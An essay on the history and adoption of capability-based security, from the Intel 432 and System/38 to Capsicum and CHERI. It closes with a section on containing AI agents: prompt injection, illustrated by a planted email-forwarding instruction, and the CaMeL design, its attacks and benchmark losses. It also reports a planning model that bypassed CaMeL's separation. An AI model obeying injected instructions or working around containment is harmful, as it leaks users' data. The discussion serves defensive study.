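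The 8086 went on sale in 1978, three years before the 432. House concedes that programmers preferred Motorola's 68000, which had a flat 32-bit address space, while the 8086 divided memory into segments of 64K bytes. Intel responded with a sales campaign called Operation Crush, run mostly in 1980. Intel says that it budgeted $2 million for advertising, having never before spent more than a few hundred thousand, and that over a thousand employees took part. In 1981 IBM chose a version of the 8086 for its personal computer, and software companies followed IBM.

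That same year Intel released the 432. The three chips cost $1,500 and an evaluation kit $4,250. A customer who wanted to write Ada programs also needed a $30,000 compiler and a $50,000 hardware link to transfer the compiled code. The kit, compiler and link came to $84,250, and the compiler ran only on a VAX or an IBM mainframe. Intel expected to sell 10,000 sets of chips in the first year. The Chip Letter found no published record of how many it sold, and no trace online of any useful software written for the machine. Intel's 286, released in 1982, was about four times as fast as the 432 and could run programs written for the 8086.

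Intel officially canceled the 432 in 1986. It eventually admitted to spending about $25 million on the project. Other estimates go up to $100 million, and Colwell mentions hundreds of millions in a post on Smotherman's page. Moore accepted much of the blame and said Intel had been so aggressive that performance was "way below par".

Tandem's evaluation of the Intel 432 shows how little chance the machine's protection had to impress a buyer. Tandem made computers for customers who needed them to run without interruption, and it invited Intel to present the 432 while planning its second machine. Shipman, in *The costs of modularity*, recalls an impressive slide show, full of connections between Intel parts. Then a colleague, probably Tom Blease, asked how long a procedure call took. When the presenter looked it up and answered 250 microseconds, the colleague walked out, followed by most of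 the software department.

That was 50 times as long as a call took on Tandem's first machine. Shipman tells this as a funny story decades later, so the details may be embellished. But Tandem should have been an ideal customer for a processor that kept a faulty module from damaging the others, and the engineers apparently didn't wait to hear about this protection.

Intel kept working on the 432's ideas for a while. According to *Intel iAPX-432 Micromainframe*, the last release of the 432 probably never went to customers. Intel and the German manufacturer Siemens used it in-house to write the operating system for BiiN, their joint computer project. Intel also used parts of the 432's design in the i960, a simpler and faster processor sold for use inside other equipment. The Chip Letter calls the i960 moderately successful. Makers of such equipment usually choose or write all of its software,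 so the i960 did not need the huge collection of existing programs that a desktop computer did.

### Telephone exchanges and shared mainframes

Plessey sold the System 250 to telephone companies, which needed their exchanges to connect calls and had no reason to care whether the computer inside could run other software. They could count how often an exchange failed, and they lost money each time. Plessey could therefore sell capabilities as a way to make exchanges reliable, without persuading customers to care about access control.

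Success in such a market doesn't help a machine sell in others. A program for switching telephone calls is of no use to an insurance company, so the exchanges Plessey sold did nothing to make the System 250 more attractive to buyers in other industries.

KeyKOS also began with a particular business, Tymshare's sale of time on shared mainframes. A company that charges many customers for one machine has obvious uses for space banks and meters, and it bears much of the loss if one customer's program damages another's data.

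Tymshare became part of McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft manufacturer, and in 1985 Key Logic took over KeyKOS. Key Logic then had to sell the system to companies that ran their own computers, which was much harder. By 1990, according to Hardy, it was presenting KeyKOS as a microkernel on which customers could run Unix or IBM's VM/CMS, and it also offered a high-performance transaction processor. KeyKOS had run on mainframes from IBM, Amdahl and NAS, so customers didn't necessarily need new hardware.

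But these customers could already run Unix or VM without KeyKOS. They would have paid a small company for an extra layer whose main benefit to their existing programs was fast recovery from power failures. It isn't clear how many bought it, or exactly why the business ended. The most likely explanation is that Key Logic was selling a way for customers who didn't trust each other to share a computer, just as computers were becoming cheap enough for each customer to buy their own.

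### The capability machine that sold

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and began delivering it in 1980. It was a business computer meant for databases and transactions such as orders and payments. At first it came with only two programming languages, COBOL and RPG III, both made for business programs. Trade magazines estimated that IBM sold about 20,000 in the first five years.

Its capabilities are 16-byte "pointers", which programs can keep in the same segment as ordinary data. The hardware prevents forgery by tagging memory. Each 32-bit word has a hidden tag bit, so a pointer occupies four words and has four tags. As Levy describes, the protection works like this:

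1. When a program stores a pointer with one of the proper pointer instructions, the hardware sets all four tags to 1.
2. If the program later changes any part of the pointer with an ordinary data instruction, the machine turns off the tag of the word it changed.
3. When a program tries to use the pointer, the machine checks that all four tags are on and that the pointer begins at an address divisible by 16. The second check stops a program from combining the end of one pointer with the beginning of the next.

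The system also has to preserve the tags on disk. Each disk page has 512 bytes of data and an 8-byte header, which records whether the page contains pointers and where the first one is. The system saves the page's tags in unused bytes of that first pointer and restores them when it reads the page back. Wilkes and Needham had worried that a system with tags would need long scans to find capabilities when writing to disk, and IBM's header is a fairly elegant solution to that problem.

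The system also never reuses an object's identifier. Programs use the same kind of 64-bit virtual address for objects on disk and in memory, but the hardware handles only 48 of these bits. The other 16 are stored in the segment's header. If they don't match those in the pointer, the pointer's object no longer exists and the access fails.

IBM combined this with access control based on users. Each user has a profile, which lists the objects he owns and what he may do with other people's. A pointer can either carry access rights itself or leave the decision to the profile:

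| | Authorized pointer | Unauthorized pointer |
|---|---|---|
| **Contents** | the object's identifier and access rights | the object's identifier |
| **Check of the user's profile** | when the system creates the pointer | when a program uses it |
| **After the owner withdraws the user's access** | the pointer still works | the pointer stops working |
| **If the user passes it on** | the recipient gets access | the recipient needs permission in his own profile |

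Suppose a clerk's program has a pointer to the salary file, and the clerk moves to another department. If the pointer is unauthorized, the personnel manager can remove the file from the clerk's profile, and the program's next attempt to read it will fail. An authorized pointer would keep working as long as the file existed, but it is faster to use because the system doesn't have to consult the profile. Only a user with special authority over an object can create an authorized pointer to it.

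Only the authorized pointer is a true capability, because the unauthorized one relies on ambient authority. Unauthorized pointers also make sharing awkward. To give a colleague a structure made of many segments, the owner has to add permission for each segment to the colleague's profile.

The System/38 also let some programs do more than their users could. A program's owner could have it "adopt" the owner's profile, so that it ran with the authority of both owner and caller. A clerk could then use a payroll program to record his hours without being able to alter the payroll file himself. This is similar to setuid on Unix. A program with two profiles and an unauthorized pointer could fail in the same way as Tymshare's compiler, though Levy doesn't discuss this danger.

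### How the machine stayed hidden

Most System/38 programmers never had to think about any of this. Their compilers produced instructions for an idealized machine that had no registers and treated all storage as directly addressable. No real processor executed these instructions, so when someone installed a program, the system translated it into the actual machine's code and stored the result inside a program object, where nobody could examine it.

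IBM wanted this layer mainly so that it could change the hardware without breaking its customers' programs. The layer also removed the conflict between capabilities and existing C code. COBOL and RPG programmers did not habitually turn numbers into addresses, and IBM controlled the compilers and translator that processed every program. The operating system and its related products took about 900,000 lines of high-level code and another 400,000 lines of microcode support, which few other companies could have afforded to develop.

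Customers couldn't easily move programs to the System/38 from the System/34, IBM's best-selling small business computer, and the System/38 cost much more. In 1983 IBM introduced the System/36, an improved System/34, for customers who didn't want to switch. Even loyal IBM customers weren't always willing to rewrite their software. IBM still reportedly made high profits on each System/38.

Probably few customers bought one for its capabilities. They got an integrated database and a machine from a supplier they trusted. But the capabilities evidently didn't put them off, which can't be said of the 432.

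### What the AS/400 gave up

In 1988 IBM replaced the System/36 and System/38 with the AS/400, which could run software from both and was much more successful. But the AS/400 did not keep the System/38's authorized pointers. If it had, capabilities would have had a secure place in business computing.

IBM "had to take the capabilities out of the pointers for all user code" to get C2 certification, one of the middle classes in the government's security criteria, according to Frank Soltis, one of the designers of the System/38. Soltis concluded that the AS/400 was not a capability-based machine, in a message that Carr (1998) passed on to a mailing list in *Capability Based Addressing*. The operating system itself continued to use capabilities.

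Soltis doesn't say in the message which requirement caused the problem. It was probably revocation, since an owner who removed a user's permission couldn't stop that user's existing authorized pointers from working. This is the clearest case in which one of the objections in principle changed a commercial product. It is also odd, because the system already offered a revocable pointer as an option.

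The translation layer that had protected programmers from hardware changes probably made this change easier too. Most programs could keep using pointers as before, even though the rights now came from somewhere else. Soltis similarly said that IBM could introduce longer addresses without any changes to user code.

The AS/400 kept the tags, so a program still couldn't turn an arbitrary number into a pointer. That prevents many errors and some attacks. But the user's profile, rather than the pointer, now determines what a program may do with an object, as an access token does on Windows. A malicious program that a manager runs can therefore reach whatever the manager can reach. Specialists have disagreed about how much of the pointer protection on later models depends on software rather than hardware.

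Later protection came in optional levels. IBM's *Security level 40* explains that at this level and above, the system blocks operations that threaten its integrity. At lower levels, it allows most of them and logs a warning if auditing is on. Level 50 is stricter and is meant to satisfy the C2 criteria. According to Silent Signal's *Below MI*, few customers use it, probably because it causes problems with third-party software. Below level 50, the operating system doesn't use the processor's mechanism for limiting which segments a process can reach.

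### Anderson's economic explanation

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that poor security results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His argument gives a general explanation for why protection such as capabilities fails to win adoption.

Anderson's argument is partly about network effects. A computer becomes more valuable to its owner as more people use the same kind, because software companies write for the most popular one. Customers then buy it for the software, which attracts more software companies. Switching later means replacing programs and retraining staff, so the early leader tends to stay ahead. Anderson sums up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which is rational for a company under these conditions.

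A company competing to establish a platform needs software developers even more than it needs users. Strict protection makes developers' work harder, because they have to determine what access each program needs and handle every refusal. Anderson therefore expected popular systems to have weak protection or to let developers bypass it. On Windows NT, for example, most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made its access controls largely irrelevant. He also thought it unlikely that any mass-market system would soon have what KeyKOS tried to provide, a security-critical part small enough to check thoroughly.

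Buyers may not reward good security even if they want it, because they can't tell which products have it. Anderson compares this to a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will offer at most the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a customer who can't distinguish a secure operating system from an insecure one with good advertising has no reason to pay extra for the secure one. Anderson and Moore later wrote that many software markets have aspects of this problem.

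The person who could prevent the damage often doesn't suffer it. Anderson observes that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from viruses but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking someone else. His best evidence comes from customers' complaints about cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American ones, although they spent more on security.

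### Testing it against the cases

The economic account fits KeyKOS and Plessey well. Key Logic had to compete with systems for which its customers already owned software. Plessey's customers were in much the same position as the American banks, since they paid for their own failures and could measure reliability, and they bought the protection.

Network effects explain the 432's failure less well. The 8086 did gain from being early, familiar and good enough, and by 1982 its software gave it a large advantage. But Tandem wrote its own system software and would have suffered from its own failures, so by Anderson's reasoning it should have valued the protection the 432 offered. It rejected the 432 because procedure calls were slow. A faster 432 might still have lost to the 8086, but the 432's slowness is enough to explain why it lost.

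The 8086 was also less firmly established before 1981 than it may seem. Intel had to spend heavily on a campaign to sell it against a competitor that programmers preferred. If the 432 had been ready in 1978 and run at a reasonable speed, the same campaign could have built a software base for a capability machine.

Developers wrote for the System/38 despite its strict protection, which counts against the claim that such protection drives developers away. IBM hid the extra work in its compilers and translator. Anderson's argument applies when developers have to handle the protection themselves, as they would on EROS. The later reluctance to use level 50 fits this narrower version of the argument, since the companies whose software it disrupted would have had to change their programs.

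The AS/400 is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. IBM already had the customers, the software and acceptable speed when it took capabilities away from user programs. It did so to earn a government security rating, which buyers who cared about security could see. Anderson notes that under the Orange Book the party relying on the system did the evaluating, an arrangement he preferred to one in which the vendor pays.

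Anderson's explanation of why a popular system can have weak protection applies to every strict method of protection, including the access controls that developers bypassed on Windows NT. It therefore doesn't explain why access control lists became the standard instead of capabilities. Programmers had already learned from Unix and earlier systems to expect files with owners and permissions, and network effects would preserve that expectation. If developers had encountered capabilities first, network effects would have preserved a different expectation just as well.

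## Capabilities added to existing systems: Capsicum, CHERI and others

Adopting EROS meant giving up Unix, and the 432 required a new processor as well. Since about 2010, several projects have added capabilities to systems that people already use. Their results help test the earlier explanations. If slowness and incompatibility kept capabilities marginal, designs that reduce both should spread.

### Capsicum

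Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Capsicum*, built it on Unix file descriptors and let a program give up the power to open files by name partway through its run:

1. The program starts with all the user's authority and opens the files and connections it will need.
2. It narrows its descriptors. On ordinary Unix, even a read-only descriptor can let a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum can wrap the descriptor in a capability that allows only selected operations, using about 60 possible rights.
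3. It calls "cap_enter", which puts it in capability mode. Nothing can undo this, and any process it starts is in capability mode too.
4. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that depend on global names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program can still use the descriptors it holds, and other programs can send it more.

A descriptor can also refer to a directory. If descriptor 4 refers to /lib, a program in capability mode can use it to open "libc.so.7" in that directory, but not "../etc/passwd", which leads out of it. Watson and colleagues banned ".." in such paths altogether because two cooperating programs could otherwise escape by moving directories while the kernel was checking a path.

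They converted four programs:

| Program | Purpose | Lines added or changed | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **tcpdump** | displays network traffic | about 10 | too small to notice |
| **dhclient** | obtains a network address | 2 | too small to notice |
| **gzip** | compresses files | 409 | 2.4 milliseconds per run |
| **Chromium** | web browser | about 100 | no timing |

The code in tcpdump that interprets network traffic had a long history of security bugs. The program opens what it needs and then processes traffic in a loop, so adding two lines of code before the loop was enough to confine it. A few more lines stopped it from reading the user's keystrokes. But looking up the names of computers no longer worked, because the library code for this doesn't open its settings file until a program first needs a name, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode. The researchers switched to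 a version that passes such requests to a separate program. Many libraries delay opening files like this, so a programmer can't easily list everything a program will need.

The changes to gzip were larger because the researchers had to move the compression code into a separate process. The new version at first seemed faster than the old one because they had forgotten to send the user's chosen compression level to the new process, so the two versions were not doing the same work. The compiler could not detect the mistake. Chromium, which had 4.3 million lines of code, needed only 100 lines of changes because Google had already divided it into processes.

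Capsicum is fast because programs still call the kernel directly, whereas programs on KeyNIX sent messages to other domains. Using a descriptor through a capability adds about 0.06 microseconds, which is 10 percent of the time for a very short operation and 4 percent for reading 10,000 bytes. Capsicum's developers took these measurements themselves, but they compared two versions of FreeBSD on one machine, which is a closer comparison than EROS against Linux.

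Capsicum ran existing software at nearly full speed and needed no new hardware. It became a standard part of FreeBSD. Google engineers adapted it for Linux, but Linux's developers never accepted it into the main kernel, and neither Windows nor macOS uses it. Watson and colleagues had predicted the main difficulty, calling programmability "the single largest problem" because dividing a program turns it into several programs that exchange messages. The program's developers have to decide where to divide it, and can't easily tell whether the division improves security.

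### A pointer with limits

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) changes the processor instead. Researchers at Cambridge and at SRI, where PSOS was designed, developed it to protect individual pointers in ordinary C programs. It can be added to several kinds of processor, including RISC-V, an open design that any manufacturer can use.

On a 64-bit CHERI machine, a pointer is a capability of 128 bits, plus a hidden tag. It contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and permissions such as reading or writing. RISC-V International (2024), in its CHERI specification, sets out rules that keep programs from gaining access:

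- A program can make a capability only from one it already has.
- The new capability can have the same bounds and permissions or narrower ones, but never wider ones.
- If a program tries to widen a capability, or overwrites part of it with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag.
- If a program tries to use a capability without its tag, the processor stops the operation with an exception (an error signal).

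When the machine starts, the first software receives capabilities for all of memory, and every other capability comes from these.

Suppose a program stores a visitor's name in an array of 16 bytes at address 40,000. The next byte, at 40,016, records whether the visitor is an administrator. The pointer to the array has a lower bound of 40,000 and an upper bound of 40,016, which is the first address it may not use. The program doesn't check the length of names, and an attacker enters one with 17 characters:

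1. The program writes the first 16 characters at addresses 40,000 to 40,015. The processor checks each write against the bounds and allows it.
2. It moves the pointer to 40,016. The tag stays set, because C programs often move a pointer past the end of an array without using it there.
3. It tries to write the last character. The address is not below the upper bound, so the processor raises an exception.
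4. The operating system normally stops the program. The administrator byte keeps its old value.

On a conventional processor, the write would succeed and might make the attacker an administrator.

CHERI avoids some of the problems that C caused on older capability machines. Pointers and data can share a record, the standard routine for copying memory preserves the tags, and the compiler gives each array its own bounds.

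### What conversion involves

UKRI (2025), the British research funding agency that supported CHERI, claims that developers can use it without rewriting much existing code. The most favorable evidence comes from a pilot study of desktop software, described in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021). Watson and Ben Laurie, two of the people behind Capsicum, led the company that did the study. The team changed only about 1,600 of roughly six million lines (0.026 percent), though it included people who knew CHERI extremely well.

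Programs that manage their own memory are harder to convert. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found three kinds of code that needed manual changes:

- **Alignment:** some code packed pointers tightly, but CHERI requires each capability to start at an address divisible by 16.
- **Arithmetic on pointers:** some code altered the bits of a pointer directly, which removed its bounds and permissions.
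- **Subdivided memory:** some code reserved one large area and split it up itself. Every piece then had a pointer to the whole area until the researchers narrowed it.

Programming language interpreters depend heavily on such tricks. Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026), in *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI*, ported the Ruby interpreter to CHERI and traced most of the difficulties to behavior the C standard doesn't define. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of British defense projects, found that most teams had some success but that the extra work made the claim of minimal changes "contestable".

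The larger pointers also use more memory. A record with an eight-byte number and a pointer grows from 16 bytes to 32, because the pointer doubles in size and must start at a multiple of 16. A 64-byte block of the processor's cache then holds two such records instead of four, so a program that follows many pointers will wait for memory more often.

On small chips, the circuits matter too. Orensanz Martinez (2026), in *CHERI Mocha*, gives the size of Ibex, a simple RISC-V processor, in thousands of standard logic gates:

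| Version of Ibex | Size |
|---|---|
| **No memory protection** | 57 |
| **Conventional memory protection** | 81 |
| **CHERIoT, the CHERI design for small devices** | 90 |

CHERIoT takes up 58 percent more area than the unprotected processor but 11 percent more than the one with conventional protection. The extra area is modest for a manufacturer that already includes conventional protection.

Bounds don't stop an old capability from reaching memory that a program has released and reused. A system can hold released memory back from reuse until it has searched for old capabilities, as Plessey did with its table entries. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that protecting such memory adds overhead and complexity, and the defense study warns that it can also break compatibility.

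A weaker method, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), is easier to adopt. It gives each block of memory and the pointers to it the same number, and the processor reports an access if the numbers differ. Only 16 numbers are possible, so a bad pointer sometimes matches by chance. But to use MTE, the database researchers had to change only the code that allocates memory. Apple began using an enhanced version of MTE in iPhones in 2025, when no phone yet used CHERI.

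### Memory safety and compartments

Preventing memory errors doesn't restrict a program to the least authority it needs. A card game recompiled for CHERI can still read its user's mail, because doing so requires no memory error.

To limit what each part of a program can do, developers have to divide it into compartments, each with its own capabilities. CHERI lets several compartments share one process, whereas Capsicum puts them in separate processes. *CAPIO* (2025) describes work by Ferraro and colleagues that separated an application from its networking code, so that an overflow in that code could no longer corrupt the application.

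The hardware reduces the overhead of enforcing such boundaries, but developers still have to choose them and decide what may cross. The small number of changes in the desktop study is therefore a poor measure of the work needed to contain a malicious or faulty part of a program. Even with compartments, someone has to stop each part from asking the operating system for access that its memory capabilities don't give it.

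### From prototype to product

Arm built the most powerful CHERI machine so far, Morello, which has a four-core processor and runs full operating systems. The University of Cambridge says British companies could get boards for testing from 2022 through a government program, Digital Security by Design. But Morello was only a prototype, and *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, a proposal to add CHERI to the widely used LLVM compiler, left it out partly because so few boards existed.

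The British government has paid for much of CHERI's development. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) puts public funding at over £80 million and industry's contribution at £200 million in *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025). The department considered the technology ready for commercial use, but complained in *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (2025) of "a pattern of underinvestment" by private companies. Public money also supports software work. Oliver's *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (2026) reports that Wind River won a public contract to move VxWorks, its operating system for industrial and aerospace equipment, to CHERI on RISC-V.

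The first products are small chips for embedded devices. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) announced a stable version of the design, with two processors that use it. SCI Semiconductor was then waiting for its first ICENI chips to come back from the factory and planned mass production in 2026. The company has customers but still depends heavily on the state. By September 2026 it had orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026).

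OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chips are already in Chromebooks, is adding CHERIoT to its next design as an option. Customers with certified software can leave it off and change nothing. This makes the chip easier to sell, but lets customers keep delaying the move to CHERIoT. OpenTitan and SCI both argue that AI tools for finding security bugs make memory safety more urgent, which could increase demand.

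Standardization has taken longer than planned. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set a target of August 2025 for final approval. In May 2026 the specification was still a draft, and LLVM's *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) shows that its developers were only starting to add support. Chip designers who commit to the draft risk having to redo their work if it changes.

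The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) concludes that most users are still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots. The alliance promotes CHERI, so it has no reason to understate adoption. The assessment lists the main barriers as a shortage of production chips, fragmented programming tools, missing skills, gaps in certification, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand.

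### Systems designed around capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel in which programs need capabilities for every kernel service and even for the memory that the kernel uses on their behalf. In 2009 its developers in Australia completed a mathematical proof that its C code matched its specification, which PSOS's designers had hoped to do for their own system. In a US defense research project, Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4. Professional attackers who started with control of one part of its software could not break into the rest. The Chinese carmaker NIO has also built seL4 into the operating system for its cars. Most uses are in equipment of this kind, where one manufacturer chooses all the software. Developers often run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which protects the rest of the system from Linux but doesn't give the programs inside Linux least authority.

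Google's Fuchsia is a complete operating system for consumer devices. Programs refer to kernel objects through "handles". Each handle carries rights, and a program can make a copy that carries fewer. Fuchsia has no file tree that every program can see. Each component declares what it needs, and the system gives it a private set of names for those things. In 2021 Google began replacing the Linux-based software on its Nest Hub smart displays with Fuchsia, through an ordinary update. Owners didn't have to replace any programs, because Google supplied the software. Fuchsia has not replaced Android on phones, where millions of existing apps would have to keep working.

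WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, first made for web browsers. A WebAssembly program can reach anything outside its own memory only through functions that its host provides. Its system interface, WASI, gives programs that run outside browsers standard functions for files, clocks and network connections. To open a file, a program needs a descriptor for a directory that contains the file, much as in Capsicum, which influenced the design. To keep old code working, the C library translates a call to open a path into a request relative to one of the directories the host has supplied. Cloud companies such as Fastly use WASI to run customers' code on shared servers, the same business for which Tymshare built KeyKOS. But developers have to recompile their programs, and some programs depend on Unix features that WASI lacks.

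### Sandboxes on conventional systems

While the developers of these projects looked for users, the makers of phones and browsers limited programs in other ways. Android gives each app its own user account, as course notes from the University of Washington explain. The old check on the user's identity then applies to the app, so a card game can't open the mail app's files. On older systems, administrators created such accounts only for a few special programs. Android could give one to every app because it was new and had no existing programs to break.

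Phones and newer desktop systems have also adopted file pickers that work like CapDesk's powerbox, but without the rest of the capability system. Apple uses the name Powerbox for this part of the macOS sandbox.

Chromium shows how much work it took to confine part of a program on systems that weren't designed for it. Watson and colleagues counted the lines of code or policy in each of its sandboxes in 2010:

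| Operating system and method | Lines |
|---|---|
| **Windows, with access control lists** | 22,350 |
| **Linux, with seccomp (a limit on calls to the kernel)** | 11,301 |
| **Linux, with chroot (a restricted file tree)** | 605 |
| **Mac OS X, with Seatbelt (a separate policy file)** | 560 |
| **Linux, with SELinux (administrator-defined labels)** | 200 |
| **FreeBSD, with Capsicum** | about 100 |

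Chromium's Windows sandbox ran the code that displays web pages under an identity that appeared on no access list. That code couldn't reach the user's protected files, but it could still reach the network and USB sticks in a format without access lists. Most of the sandbox's own code passed legitimate requests to a trusted process. Google accepted this work because Chromium had to run on the systems people used. The Capsicum version was the shortest, but it protected only FreeBSD users. Chromium's sandboxes have changed since then, so this comparison applies only to the choice developers faced at the time.

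Linux containers give a program its own view of files, processes and network connections. An unmodified server can still try to open any path, but it finds only the files in its container. This resembles the small emulated systems that Miller and colleagues recommended for old programs. Companies adopted containers largely because they make it easy to install a program with the libraries it needs, and got the isolation as well.

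Code inside all these sandboxes still has ambient authority. On Android, for example, an advertising library in an app can normally use whatever permissions the user has given the app. A capability system could give the library access only to the network and one area of the screen, but the developer would have to separate the library from the rest of the app.

### Which barriers fell

Speed is no longer much of a barrier. Capsicum's checks take a fraction of a microsecond, and CHERI's circuits fit on a small, inexpensive chip. Compatibility has also improved greatly for software that keeps its structure. Developers can often make a C program memory-safe by recompiling it, or confine a simple utility with a few lines of code. Dividing a large program into parts with different rights still takes substantial work.

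Capsicum is a better test of the earlier explanations than CHERI, because CHERI has to wait for new chips, so its slow start doesn't show that buyers have rejected it. Capsicum was free, fast and compatible with existing programs, yet it hardly spread beyond FreeBSD, so poor speed and compatibility can't be the whole explanation. The older objections to capabilities, about revocation and military classifications, don't seem to explain the rest either, because the CHERI Alliance doesn't include them in its list of barriers.

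Weak demand is on that list, as one would expect from Anderson's argument. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) refers to "observed market failures" and proposes a common standard, partly so that customers can state what protection they want. At present a device maker pays for the new chip and the conversion, while its customers receive most of the benefit and have trouble measuring it. Conventional sandboxes weaken demand further by preventing some of the same damage without new hardware.

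Strict limits on programs have spread most widely where one company could impose them. Developers who wanted to reach Android users had to accept that their apps would run under separate accounts, and Google could change the operating system on its own displays without asking anyone to rewrite a program. Outside FreeBSD, no single owner could impose Capsicum, so each developer had to decide whether it was worth the extra work.

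## Would strict containment designs for AI agents be adopted?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service. It usually runs with its user's full authority, as a card game does on Windows. Unlike the card game, an agent can misuse that authority even if its developer is honest, because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. If a web page contains the words "forward the user's emails to this address", the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it makes the agent a confused deputy. According to Schmidt Sciences, which funds work on the problem, researchers tricked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Atlas, within hours of its release by hiding text in ordinary pages.

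Several research groups have proposed containment designs, which limit what an agent can do even if an attacker completely fools the model. The history of capability systems suggests that sound protection may not be enough to get these designs adopted. Intel's 432 was too slow, EROS had too few programs, and device makers have been reluctant to pay for CHERI when most of the benefit goes to their customers. A containment design for agents could go unadopted for the same reasons if it makes agents slower or less able, breaks the tools people already use, or protects people who don't pay for it.

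### How CaMeL handles one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a leading design of this kind, CaMeL, which is short for "capabilities for machine learning". It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, to divide the work between two language models. One model plans the task and never sees untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but can't use tools.

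Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
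2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs this program. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the second model, which returns the document's name and Bob's address. The planning model never sees these answers. Because they came from the notes, the interpreter treats them as untrusted too.
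4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might require that the recipient be someone the user already trusts and that he be allowed to read the document. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose an attacker has added to the notes an instruction to forward all the user's emails. The instruction may affect the second model's output, but that model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards emails, so the attack fails before the interpreter checks any policy.

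A subtler attacker makes the second model return a false address for Bob. The program already has a step that sends the document to whatever address the model returns, so only the check in step 5 can stop the theft. Willison's original design lacked this check, and he credits the paper with finding the flaw.

CaMeL's "capabilities" are the tags on the data, not references that carry a right to use something, so they are closer to the military's sensitivity labels than to Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities. CaMeL still applies the older idea to the second model, which can only return an answer to its caller, like a program in a KeyKOS compartment without holes.

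### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks such as managing email and paying bills, with attacks hidden in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84 percent. That loss would be small, but other researchers have measured larger ones.

*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 31 percent to zero, but also reduced completed tasks from 64 percent to 30 percent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with the newer GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with the two models separated but no policies in force, and 18 with the policies on.

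Both papers present rival designs, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, also reports a substantial loss. In tests of five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, even with no policies set.

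Without policies, the loss comes mainly from the planning model having to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open a table, notice how the dates are written and adjust. CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance, so the researchers added a description of each tool's output. The method doesn't suit tasks like "do what my manager asks in this email" at all, because the steps can't be planned without reading the email.

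Policies also make some tasks fail. In some of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and act on its contents. Because the file is untrusted, a strict policy blocks the action. With the policies off, Garby and colleagues found that the planning model got around the separation on one such task. It wrote a program that read the file and had a tool ready for each kind of instruction the file might contain, which let an attacker's instructions through.

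Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder still to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planning model writes out in advance what to do for each screen that might appear. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for the AgentDojo benchmark. The system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected agents. An attacker could also get the agent to click on a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, because the plan included closing cookie notices.

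The performance loss seems to shrink as models improve. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average. Better planning may help CaMeL as a better compiler would have helped the 432. But a 13-point loss is still large enough for a customer to notice.

### Who decides what an agent may do

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. This is harder than setting permissions for an ordinary program, because the program's developer knows what it is for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent's task comes from a user who may know nothing about security, and that the agent typically has access to every tool, including those the task doesn't need.

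Researchers have proposed ways to narrow an agent's access. *AC4A* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar. He currently has to give it access to the whole calendar service, so it could also read or change his other appointments. AC4A lets him grant access to only part of a service or web page, with permissions inspired by those of the Unix file system.

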